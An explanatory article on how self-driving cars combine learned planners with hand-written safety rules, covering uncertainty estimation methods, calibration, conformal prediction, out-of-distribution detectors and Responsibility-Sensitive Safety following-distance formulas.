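# Learned uncertainty and hand-written safety rules in self-driving cars

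## How a self-driving car decides, and where rules and uncertainty enter

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. It uses data from cameras and, in many cars, from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A part of the software called the planner repeatedly chooses a trajectory, a sequence of planned positions and speeds for the next few seconds.

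Engineers can constrain the car's choice with hand-written rules, which are explicit conditions it must satisfy, such as a minimum following distance. They can also leave more of the choice to neural networks, which learn from driving data or in simulation and can attach probabilities to their outputs, such as an 80 per cent probability that a shape ahead is a cyclist. Many deployed systems combine the two by using rules to constrain a learned planner. People can read and check a rule, but nobody can write one for every situation. A network produces an output in any situation, though its probabilities may be wrong. Whether planning with probabilities could make the rules unnecessary is still disputed, and the answer depends partly on how the parts of the software fit together.

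### From sensors to steering

The older, modular design is a chain of separate programs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual ones. Perception detects and classifies objects, finds the drivable surface, and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. Prediction forecasts their trajectories over several seconds. Planning generates a safe and comfortable trajectory for the car, and control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

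Planning has its own internal layers. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, separate the route to the destination, the choice of behaviour (follow, yield, change lane) and the detailed trajectory. They write the last of these as an optimisation problem:

$$\text{minimise}\quad J = J_N(x_N) + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} J_k(x_k, u_k)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),\quad x_{\min} \le x_k \le x_{\max},\quad u_{\min} \le u_k \le u_{\max},\quad x_k \in \Omega_{free}$$

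Here $x_k$ is the state of the car at step $k$ (such as its position and speed), $u_k$ is the control applied at that step, and $f$ describes how the car responds. The cost $J$ adds up the things engineers want to reduce, such as delay and harsh braking. The planner can accept more of one to reduce another, but it must always satisfy the constraints. The last constraint keeps the car within $\Omega_{free}$, the set of states that avoid a collision. Most of the difficulty is in computing this set, because the planner needs to know where every other road user will be, and perception and prediction supply only estimates.

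Engineers can trace a fault in a modular system to one module and replace that module. But errors pass from one module to the next, so a planner that works perfectly can still cause an accident. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misread traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and possibly a crash.

An end-to-end model is one trained network, or a jointly trained chain of networks, that turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. ALVINN, built in 1989, used a network with 29 hidden units to turn a 30-by-32 camera image and a small laser range image into a steering direction, according to Kapse. Current models are far larger. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers typically train them first to imitate human drivers, then with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions, often in simulation, and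 receives rewards for good outcomes. Joint training adjusts every part of the model for the driving task, but when the model makes a bad decision, it is hard to find out why.

Real systems often fall between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the robotaxi company's model as passing learned embeddings, long lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning, between its parts. The model also outputs recognisable objects and road features, which a separate safety check can use.

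### An oncoming car at a junction

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2017 paper by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, illustrates why uncertainty matters with a hypothetical scene. A self-driving car approaches a junction while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception system detects the oncoming car but misses both its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane.

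Suppose each stage passes on only its best guess. The perception stage reports a car with no indicator on. The prediction stage treats this report as certain and forecasts that the car will go straight on. The planner receives a clear path and keeps its speed. The forecast is wrong and the cars collide, even though each stage responded reasonably to its input.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the loss. If the perception system estimates a 30 per cent chance that the indicator is on, and 90 per cent of signalling cars turn, compared with 5 per cent of cars that are not signalling, the probability of a turn is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 30 per cent. Rounding "probably off" to "off" at the first stage cuts that to 5 per cent, and rounding again at the second stage cuts it to zero. If a collision is a thousand times as bad as slowing down, and every turn would cause a collision,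 slowing is the better choice at any probability above one in a thousand, so it is clearly better at 30 per cent.

But a car that slows for every one-in-a-thousand chance will slow at many junctions. McAllister and colleagues acknowledged that a planner minimising only the probability of collision would never move, so somebody has to set the trade-off between safety and making progress.

Modules normally compress what they pass on in this way. Kapse notes that object detectors in modular systems typically output a bounding box and a class label and drop the rest of the scene. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joint perception and prediction, likewise finds that module interfaces often carry only selected quantities such as position and velocity.

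Something similar happened on a real road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated, the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between those labels several times before labelling her a bicycle for a while. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

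The Tempe crash is weak evidence for or against hand-written rules. Rules caused several of the failures. Objects labelled "other" got no predicted goal, and a one-second delay held back emergency braking because Uber worried about false alarms. Uber's repair also changed the rules, so that the software kept an object's track history when its label changed and no longer suppressed the brakes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber's own simulation, in which software with these and other changes began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That improvement did not require a full probabilistic pipeline. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, not the software.

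### Two kinds of uncertainty

"Thirty per cent" can stand for two different conditions. Most of the driving literature distinguishes them as Kendall and Gal (2017) do in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not remove it. For example, low sun on the oncoming car's headlights may wash out the indicator so completely that the image does not show whether it is on. A second look or a different sensor might help. In Kendall and Gal's road scenes, this uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera.

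Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model's knowledge, and it shrinks with more relevant data. The camera might capture the oncoming vehicle in perfect light, but the model could still be uncertain if the vehicle is a type of farm machine that was absent from the training set and has its indicators in an odd place. McAllister and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a measure of how similar a new situation is to earlier ones.

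The distinction matters for safety because a network can be badly wrong about the farm machine while its aleatoric estimate stays low. Kendall and Gal note that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data. In one of their examples, the model failed to pick out a footpath, and its epistemic uncertainty rose there but its aleatoric uncertainty did not. They also argue that with very large datasets it is most effective to model aleatoric uncertainty, because the data removes most epistemic uncertainty. This advice is reasonable for average accuracy but less reassuring for a car, where people worry about the rare cases missing from the data.

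An ordinary classifier's output scores are not enough to measure its uncertainty, because they may not reflect what the model has failed to learn. Usable estimates require additional methods, such as running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. The estimates also need calibration, so that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.

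### The 2017 proposal

McAllister and colleagues wanted to rebuild the whole chain around such estimates. Every component would accept probability distributions as input and emit them as output, so that doubt about an indicator would reach the planner intact. The final choice would follow Bayesian decision theory, which in its standard form picks the action with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s p(s \mid \text{observations})\, U(a, s)$$

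The sum runs over possible states of the world $s$, such as "the oncoming car turns" and "it goes straight on", and $U$ scores how good action $a$ would be in each. The approach can also favour actions that reduce uncertainty, such as edging forward for a better view. The paper also calls for joint training, because a perception network trained in isolation might give as much weight to outlining the clouds as to finding the vehicle directly ahead.

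The paper was an early proposal, a research agenda with pictures from prototype perception systems. Nobody drove the junction scene, even in simulation. Perception could pass on its uncertainty as a set of samples, each a possible version of the scene, but this was of limited use in real time, and the paper called finding an efficient representation an open problem. It reported no known work on prediction with uncertain inputs. It also warned that approximate methods can understate a model's uncertainty and that such errors may accumulate along the chain. Forecasts that ignore how other drivers react to the car were another problem it identified, because they spread out quickly. Three to ten seconds ahead, they could give every part of the road a non-negligible probability of being occupied, leaving a cautious planner with no path it would accept.

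Nine years later, the field has adopted parts of the proposal. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, including McAllister, write in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) that most autonomous vehicles still operate without capturing this uncertainty and that most trajectory predictors ignore uncertainty from upstream. Newer methods try to reduce the computation that propagation requires. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a method that samples a limited number of plausible scenes and estimates how much the plan would improve if the car knew which one was real. If the plan would hardly improve, the uncertainty can be left unresolved. This takes less computation than planning over every possible state of the world, but it is an approximation.

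### Four places for a rule

Rules can also enter at several points, and where a rule enters matters as much as its wording. A made-up rule for the junction might require the car to approach slowly enough to stop short of an oncoming car's path if that car could turn across the lane. Engineers could put this rule in any of four places.

- In the training objective, the rule becomes a reward or penalty. The model loses points in simulation whenever it approaches too fast. Nebot and Berrio Perez list legality and correct yielding among the outcomes that developers reward. Once training ends, the rule survives only as an influence on the network's weights, and nothing enforces it on a particular Tuesday at a particular junction.
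- In the scoring of candidate trajectories, the rule works while the car is driving. The planner generates many options and rates them, and an option that breaks the rule gets a worse score or drops out. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, the rule is either a term in $J$, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh, or a constraint, which nothing can. Uncertainty can enter at the same point: *SUPER-AD* (2025) carries perception uncertainty into the scores of an end-to-end model's candidates.
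- In a verifier, the rule tests the trajectory after the planner has chosen it. A rejection triggers a fallback, some simpler behaviour such as braking to a stop. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer AI-based, so even here the limits may be explicit while part of the checking is learned.
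- In the tests before release, the rule grades the software and never touches the car. Developers can replay recorded drives and rank a new version's trajectories against safety and comfort criteria. A version that takes too many junctions too fast does not ship.

Only the scoring stage and the verifier can stop a bad trajectory on the road, and both depend on perception. In the 2017 scene, the software did not detect that the oncoming car was in the turning lane, so a rule for cars in turning lanes would not have been triggered. A rule for every oncoming car would have worked, but it would also make the car slow down at every junction with traffic. Hand-written rules are therefore still subject to uncertainty, and the engineer who writes them decides in advance how to handle it. Much of the technical work on rules is about making that decision well, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety,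 a published set of formulas for safe distances and required responses.

### What "replace" could mean

People who say that learned planners will replace hand-written rules may be making either of two claims.

The narrow claim is that hand-written rules can be removed from the software that drives the car. Training would still penalise illegal or dangerous driving, and release tests would still measure it, but no explicit condition would score or veto a trajectory on the road. Tesla has moved in this direction. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as explaining that "codifying human values was really difficult".

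The broad claim is that hand-written rules can be removed everywhere, including from the rewards and the release tests. This is much harder to defend, or even to state, because a test needs a pass mark and expected utility needs a utility function. In the junction example, the thousand-to-one ratio in the utility function was a human judgement written down as a number. Some rules also aren't estimates of danger. A car must stop at a red light on an empty road, however low its planner's estimate of the probability that anything is coming. McAllister and colleagues did not propose removing such rules. They called compliance with the law a crucial requirement and described research on building logical rules into deep learning systems as extremely sparse.

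Evidence about driving could settle only the narrow claim. That claim holds if a probabilistic planner, running in the car without a rule layer, avoids the trajectories the rules would have caught, including in situations unlike its training data.

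## How a driving system estimates its own uncertainty

An ordinary neural network gives a single prediction, such as "the oncoming car will be 20 metres closer in two seconds", without indicating how wrong it could be. Engineers have several methods for getting an uncertainty estimate as well. The methods differ in how much computation they need at run time and in whether the estimate covers aleatoric uncertainty (noise and ambiguity in the data), epistemic uncertainty (gaps in what the model has learned) or both.

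### A mean and a variance

The cheapest method gives the network a second output. For an input $x$ it produces a mean $\mu(x)$, which is its best estimate, and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which is the squared error it expects. For a training example with true value $y$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x)$$

This is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a Gaussian, or bell curve. NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the model assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. A large variance reduces the penalty for errors in the first term but increases the second term.

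If the network's estimate is off by 2 metres, the loss is 7.3 for a predicted standard deviation of 0.5 metres, 2.3 for 10 metres, and 1.2 for 2 metres, which is the lowest possible for that error. The network therefore minimises its loss by predicting a standard deviation that matches its typical error, and nobody has to label the training data with uncertainties.

The extra output takes almost no computation, but it captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate depth from outdoor photographs and tested it on indoor ones. The network's average aleatoric variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461, although the scenes were unfamiliar. Its epistemic variance, which they estimated separately, rose from 2.78 to 4.87.

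### Disagreement between networks

Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires more than one model. Models that fit the training data equally well will make the same prediction where the data determines the answer, but can make different predictions where the data is sparse.

Dropout sampling gets many models out of one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off afterwards. If they leave it on and run the network $T$ times on the same image, each run gives a slightly different mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, and the total variance is approximately

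$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mu_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mu_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Kendall and Gal ran their model 50 times per image. A single run took 150 milliseconds on their 2017 hardware, and sampling often made the model 50 times slower, or 7.5 seconds per image. Chips are much faster now, but the demands on them have also grown, and repeated runs still multiply the computing time. The slowdown is smaller if only the last few layers use dropout, because the earlier layers then need to run only once.

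An ensemble instead uses several separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended five, each starting from different random weights and trained on the same data in a different order. The formula above also combines their outputs. Suppose five networks predict how far an oncoming vehicle will travel, each with a variance of 1. For an ordinary car, they predict 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres. The spread of these means adds 0.4, for a total variance of 1.4. For an unfamiliar farm machine, they predict 8, 14, 20, 26 and 32 metres. The average is still 20 and each network's variance is still 1, but the total variance is now 73, of which 72 comes from disagreement between the networks.

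Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembles matched or beat dropout sampling. The ensemble approach requires training, storing and running five networks, though they can run in parallel.

Disagreement between networks is also an incomplete measure of uncertainty on its own. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tested two ensembles that had no variance outputs. One used identical networks with different random seeds, and the other also varied the architecture slightly. The varied ensemble predicted better, but for both, the regions meant to contain 95 per cent of the true positions contained substantially fewer. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

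### Single-pass estimates

Running five or fifty networks is expensive in a car, so researchers have looked for epistemic estimates that need only one pass.

Evidential methods train a network to output a distribution over distributions. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) applied the idea to depth estimation with four outputs per pixel. In the notation of *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021), these are $\mu_0$, $\kappa$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and

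$$\text{prediction} = \mu_0,\qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{(\alpha-1)\,\kappa}$$

Roughly, $\kappa$ stands for the number of observations behind the prediction. With much evidence $\kappa$ is large and the epistemic term is small.

But nothing in the training forces $\kappa$ to measure real evidence. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, analysed a wide class of these methods, mainly for classification. They proved that the training objective pulls the output towards a target spread that does not depend on the size of the dataset. The supposed epistemic uncertainty therefore stays above zero even with infinite data, when it should vanish. They concluded that the methods work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs despite estimating uncertainty poorly. Their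 proposed remedy uses several models during training, which brings back some of the extra computation.

Density-based methods directly estimate how unfamiliar a scene is. Engineers fit a probability density to the network's internal descriptions of the training scenes, then measure how probable a new scene is under it. A low density means the training set contained few similar scenes. This method requires one small extra model. It doesn't measure how wrong the network's output is likely to be, and a familiar scene can still be hard.

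### Several possible futures

A single Gaussian poorly describes the possible paths of a driver who might turn or go straight on, because its mean lies between the two paths, where the car will almost certainly not be. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) gives a more dangerous example, in which a controller that could steer left or right around an obstacle with equal probability averages the two and drives straight into it.

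Trajectory predictors therefore often output a weighted mixture of Gaussians:

$$p(s_{1:T}\mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}(s_t;\ \mu_{k,t},\ \Sigma_{k,t})$$

Each of the $K$ components is one possible trajectory. Its weight $\pi_k$ is the probability of that trajectory, $\mu_{k,t}$ is the expected position at time $t$, and $\Sigma_{k,t}$ describes the spread around that position. At the junction, one component might represent turning across, with weight 0.3, and another going straight on, with weight 0.7. Training again minimises NLL, and one forward pass produces the whole mixture.

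The mixture weights mostly represent aleatoric uncertainty, because the same scene can lead to more than one outcome. They must add up to one in every scene, even one with a kind of vehicle that was not in the training data, so they cannot indicate that none of the predicted outcomes fits. Engineers need an ensemble of mixtures or a separate density estimate to detect that.

| Method | Extra cost while driving | Uncertainty captured |
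|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Almost none | Aleatoric |
| Dropout sampling | One more run per sample, less if only late layers use dropout | Epistemic, and aleatoric if each run outputs a variance |
| Ensemble | One more network per member | Epistemic, and aleatoric if each member outputs a variance |
| Evidential outputs | Almost none | Aleatoric, plus an epistemic number that is unreliable as a quantity |
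| Density of scene descriptions | One small extra model | Unfamiliarity of the input, a proxy for epistemic |
| Mixture of Gaussian trajectories | Almost none | Aleatoric, including ambiguity about what others intend |

### Calibration

The usual measure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort $N$ predictions into bins by stated confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with the fraction that turned out correct, and average the gaps:

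$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. A low ECE does not make a model useful. If pedestrians step off the kerb 10 per cent of the time, a model that predicts 10 per cent for every pedestrian has an ECE of zero, but the planner can't use its predictions to determine which one to slow down for. NLL is stricter because it also improves when a model separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

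Both are averages, so they can hide a dangerous group of predictions. For example, a hypothetical model might make 10,000 predictions that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, each with 90 per cent confidence. Of these, 9,500 are by day and 500 at night.

| | Predictions | Pedestrian stays | Stated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,500 | 8,650 | 90% | 91% |
| Night | 500 | 350 | 90% | 70% |
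| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 90% |

The overall expected calibration error (ECE) is exactly zero, even though pedestrians step into the road at night three times as often as the model predicts. Calculating the error separately for day and night and then averaging gives an ECE of only 2 percentage points, because so few of the predictions are made at night. Replacing the predicted probabilities with the true ones for day and night would improve the negative log-likelihood (NLL) only slightly, from 0.325 to 0.317. To find the problem, someone has to think of checking night-time pedestrians separately.

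Temperature scaling, the standard fix, divides a classifier's raw scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. It does nothing here because it uses the same number for day and night, and the overall average is already right.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It accepts any predictor, good or bad, and uses its past errors to draw a region that should contain the truth with a chosen probability. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, demonstrate it on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. For a target of 90 per cent, the procedure runs like this:

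1. Set aside $K$ trajectories that the predictor has not trained on. They used 1,000.
2. Compute a score for each one. Here the score is the distance in metres between the predicted and the true position after six seconds.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where $\delta$ is the permitted miss rate. With $\delta = 0.1$ that is the 901st smallest.
4. Draw a circle with that radius around each new prediction.

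The guarantee is

$$P(\text{new score} \le \text{radius}) \ge 1-\delta$$

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the network or the shape of its errors, but it does assume exchangeability, meaning that every order of the $K$ held-out scores and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $K+1$ ranks. With $K = 1000$, it is therefore at or below the 901st smallest held-out score at least 90 per cent of the time.

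In the experiment, the circles covered 90.1 per cent of new trajectories on average, as guaranteed, but their average radius was 24 metres. Long and colleagues used a simple predictor that assumes every car keeps its speed and heading. A learned predictor would do better, but the example shows how large the circles must be to meet the guarantee when predictions are poor. A 24-metre circle covers every lane of most roads, so a planner that had to avoid it could hardly move.

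The 90 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Long and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,000 times with different held-out trajectories, only 55 per cent of the sets gave a circle that covered 90 per cent of new cases. A stricter version widened the radius to about 27 metres and reached that coverage in essentially every trial.

### What 95 per cent coverage leaves out

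A system can meet a guarantee of 95 per cent coverage overall and still be wrong about every pedestrian on an unlit road. Suppose it makes 100,000 predictions, and 5,000 true positions fall outside their predicted regions. If 1,000 of the predictions concern pedestrians on unlit roads, all 1,000 could be misses. The other 99,000 predictions would then have 4,000 misses, or about 96 per cent coverage, and overall coverage would still be 95 per cent.

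Long and colleagues note that an exact guarantee of 95 per cent coverage in each individual scene is generally unattainable without assumptions about the data. Engineers can calibrate separately for groups they name in advance, such as night-time pedestrians, but they need held-out examples of each group, and the rarest scenes have too few. For 95 per cent coverage, the formula gives no finite radius with fewer than 19 examples, and with exactly 19 the radius is the largest error among them.

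Coverage can be lower over a whole trajectory than at any single time step. A six-second forecast in half-second steps has 12 regions. If each one separately has 95 per cent coverage, the probability that the car stays inside all 12 could be as low as 40 per cent, because the 5 per cent failures may fall on different trajectories. Engineers can calibrate the whole trajectory at once, but this makes the regions larger.

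### Estimates under distribution shift

Distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it meets, breaks exchangeability. Long and colleagues tested two kinds. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference. Calibrating on cars driving straight and testing on turning cars cut coverage from the intended 90 per cent to 66.9 per cent, so about a third of true positions fell outside the predicted region. Methods designed for shift restored the coverage with radii of 30 to 37 metres, but an engineer has to specify beforehand how large the shift could be. The drop in coverage is more worrying because turning is routine, and the two tests together show how hard it is to guess which shifts matter.

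Other uncertainty estimates also become less reliable when conditions differ from the training data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises the best-known study, by Ovadia and colleagues (2019), as finding that recalibrating a trained model fell short under such shifts, while ensembles stayed calibrated. More recent evidence is less favourable to ensembles. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images, fitting temperature scaling on clear images and then adding heavy cloud. One model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped, but large errors remained. Satellite images are very different from driving scenes, but the same problem applies because a correction fitted in clear weather contains no information about fog.

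Early work on driving found that having an uncertainty estimate did not by itself make a controller robust. Michelmore and colleagues trained end-to-end controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator, only in clear midday weather. On a roundabout, the controller with dropout was the only one of three to score perfectly in its training conditions. Its estimated probability of staying within safe bounds was 0.87 across the other dry conditions and 0.58 once rain was included. A controller that used a different approximation, a Gaussian distribution over its weights, reached 0.91 across all the weather tested.

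In 2020 Filos and colleagues, who included McAllister and Gal from the 2017 proposal, used an ensemble inside the planner. Their method, robust imitative planning, trains several models to imitate expert drivers and uses each to score how plausible a candidate trajectory is. Strong disagreement between the scores suggests an unfamiliar scene. In its most cautious form, the planner judges each trajectory by the lowest score any model gives it and picks the trajectory whose lowest score is highest.

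### The Redoubt detectors

Wang, Zhou and colleagues report newer measurements in *REDOUBT*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper. They added two detectors to four existing learned planners and tested them on nuPlan, a large planning dataset and simulator that labels its scenes with 73 types. The more common half of the types, which makes up 95 per cent of the data, served as familiar scenes. The planners never trained on the rest, such as driving through a pick-up and drop-off area.

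One detector uses a density-based method to measure how unfamiliar a scene is. It learns a smooth transformation between a simple distribution and the planner's internal descriptions of its training scenes, then runs the transformation backwards to compute how probable a new scene's description is.

The other detector estimates whether the planned trajectory will end in an at-fault collision or off the road. Human driving data contains very few crashes, so Wang and colleagues made substitute labels from geometry. They give each trajectory a penalty that rises steeply as the car comes too close to an obstacle, and label the trajectory unsafe if the penalty exceeds a threshold. Both detectors also use the probabilities that the planner assigns to its candidate trajectories.

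Wang and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. In closed-loop tests where other cars reacted to the planner, the averages over the four planners were:

| What the detector should spot | Redoubt | Comparison | Error rate at the 95% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | 82% | 76% (best alternative) | 61% of unfamiliar scenes pass as familiar |
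| At-fault collisions | 76% | 66% (planner's own confidence) | 58% of collision-free cases raise an alarm |
| Leaving the road | 79% | 67% (planner's own confidence) | 53% of compliant cases raise an alarm |

The error rates in the last column are high. If engineers set the detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar scenes, it also accepts most of the unfamiliar ones. If they set it to catch 95 per cent of collisions, it raises an alarm in more than half of the cases without a collision, which is a serious problem if the alarm triggers a fallback. A simpler measure, the entropy of the planner's trajectory probabilities (how evenly they are spread), did much worse. It detected unfamiliar scenes with an AUROC of 58 per cent, only slightly better than chance.

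On all four planners, Redoubt also ranked errors better than the kind of disagreement score Filos and colleagues used, though only in replays of recorded drives. It added 3 to 11 milliseconds per decision.

Together the two detectors caught 90.5 per cent of potentially unsafe situations. This figure overstates their performance, because Wang and colleagues counted every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even when the car drove through it without trouble, and gave no false-alarm rate for the combination. A detector that always sounded the alarm would score 100 per cent. The unfamiliar scenes were also rare types from the same dataset and sensors, so a truly novel scene could be easier or harder to detect.

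### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces movements, often with a written explanation. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia. The model first writes out reasoning about the scene, then generates a trajectory with a diffusion decoder, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path.

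The method for estimating uncertainty depends on how the model represents its actions, and the methods so far come mostly from work on robot arms. Some models choose movements from a list of discrete tokens, much as a language model chooses words. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) describes uncertainty scores for these models, based on either the probability of the chosen token or the entropy over all the options. A diffusion decoder has no such list, but it can run several times from different noise. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) does this with a closely related decoder and measures how much the next few movements vary. The model processes the images and text once and repeats only the decoding, so this takes far less computation than running a full ensemble.

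But every sample comes from the same trained weights. The spread of the samples reflects the variety of movements the model predicts, which is mainly aleatoric uncertainty. If the model has misread the scene, it may produce the same wrong path every time.

The scores also start out miscalibrated. Zollo and Zemel (2025) found this on robot tasks in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which they describe as the first study of the question. They proposed averaging the model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction and rescaling the confidence separately for each dimension of the action, both of which take little computation.

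*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested Nvidia's newer Alpamayo 1.5 and four other models on questions about road scenes, using both clean images and versions with glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens. On clean images, Alpamayo answered 45.5 per cent of questions from French driving theory tests correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 24 percentage points. Degrading the images changed both figures by little more than a point.

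Glare did more damage on questions about which objects were where in a scene. The general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 42 to 30 per cent correct, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 50 to 63 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, as those numbers suggest, its average stated confidence stayed above 90 per cent under glare. A low ECE did not guarantee a useful uncertainty score. DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving questions, had the lowest ECE on the theory test, but an uncertainty score computed from its outputs separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

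Mammen and colleagues scored answers in words. Alpamayo's trajectories come from its separate decoder, and their calibration could be better or worse.

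## Hand-written safety rules and margins that widen with uncertainty

Because a network's confidence estimates can be badly wrong, engineers often protect the car with rules that need no forecast. They decide on the worst thing another driver could reasonably do, and the rules require the car to stay safe even then. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology.

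Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that test driving alone could not show that a car was safe enough. To support a claim of one fatality per billion hours, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software. They wanted a proof instead, so they turned the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into five rules. A car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where visibility is limited and avoid any crash it can without causing another.

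### The following distance

The rule against hitting the car in front has the simplest mathematics. Two cars drive in one lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for, at a rate $b_f$. The rear car happens to be accelerating at its maximum rate $a$, and it continues to do so for its whole response time $\rho$. Only then does it brake, at a rate $b_r$ that is gentler than the front car's. If $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the distances are:

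1. During the response time, the rear car travels $v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$.
2. Its speed is then $v_r + a\rho$, so it needs another $(v_r + a\rho)^2 / 2b_r$ to stop.
3. The front car travels $v_f^2 / 2b_f$ before it stops.

The rear car must not use up the gap, so the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

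Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 - 25 = 22.0 \text{ metres}$$

This is a gap of 1.1 seconds, much shorter than the two-second rule of thumb drivers often learn. It can be this short because the front car also needs 25 metres to stop.

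The formula compares only the final positions, so we also have to show that the cars do not touch earlier. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, goes through the possible cases. Because the front car brakes harder, once the rear car is faster it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that that argument fails if the rear car has better brakes. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 5, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop in less space. But the rear car closes in by 2.9 metres before its better brakes take effect, so if the gap is any shorter, the cars collide before reaching their safe final positions. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula to cover this case.

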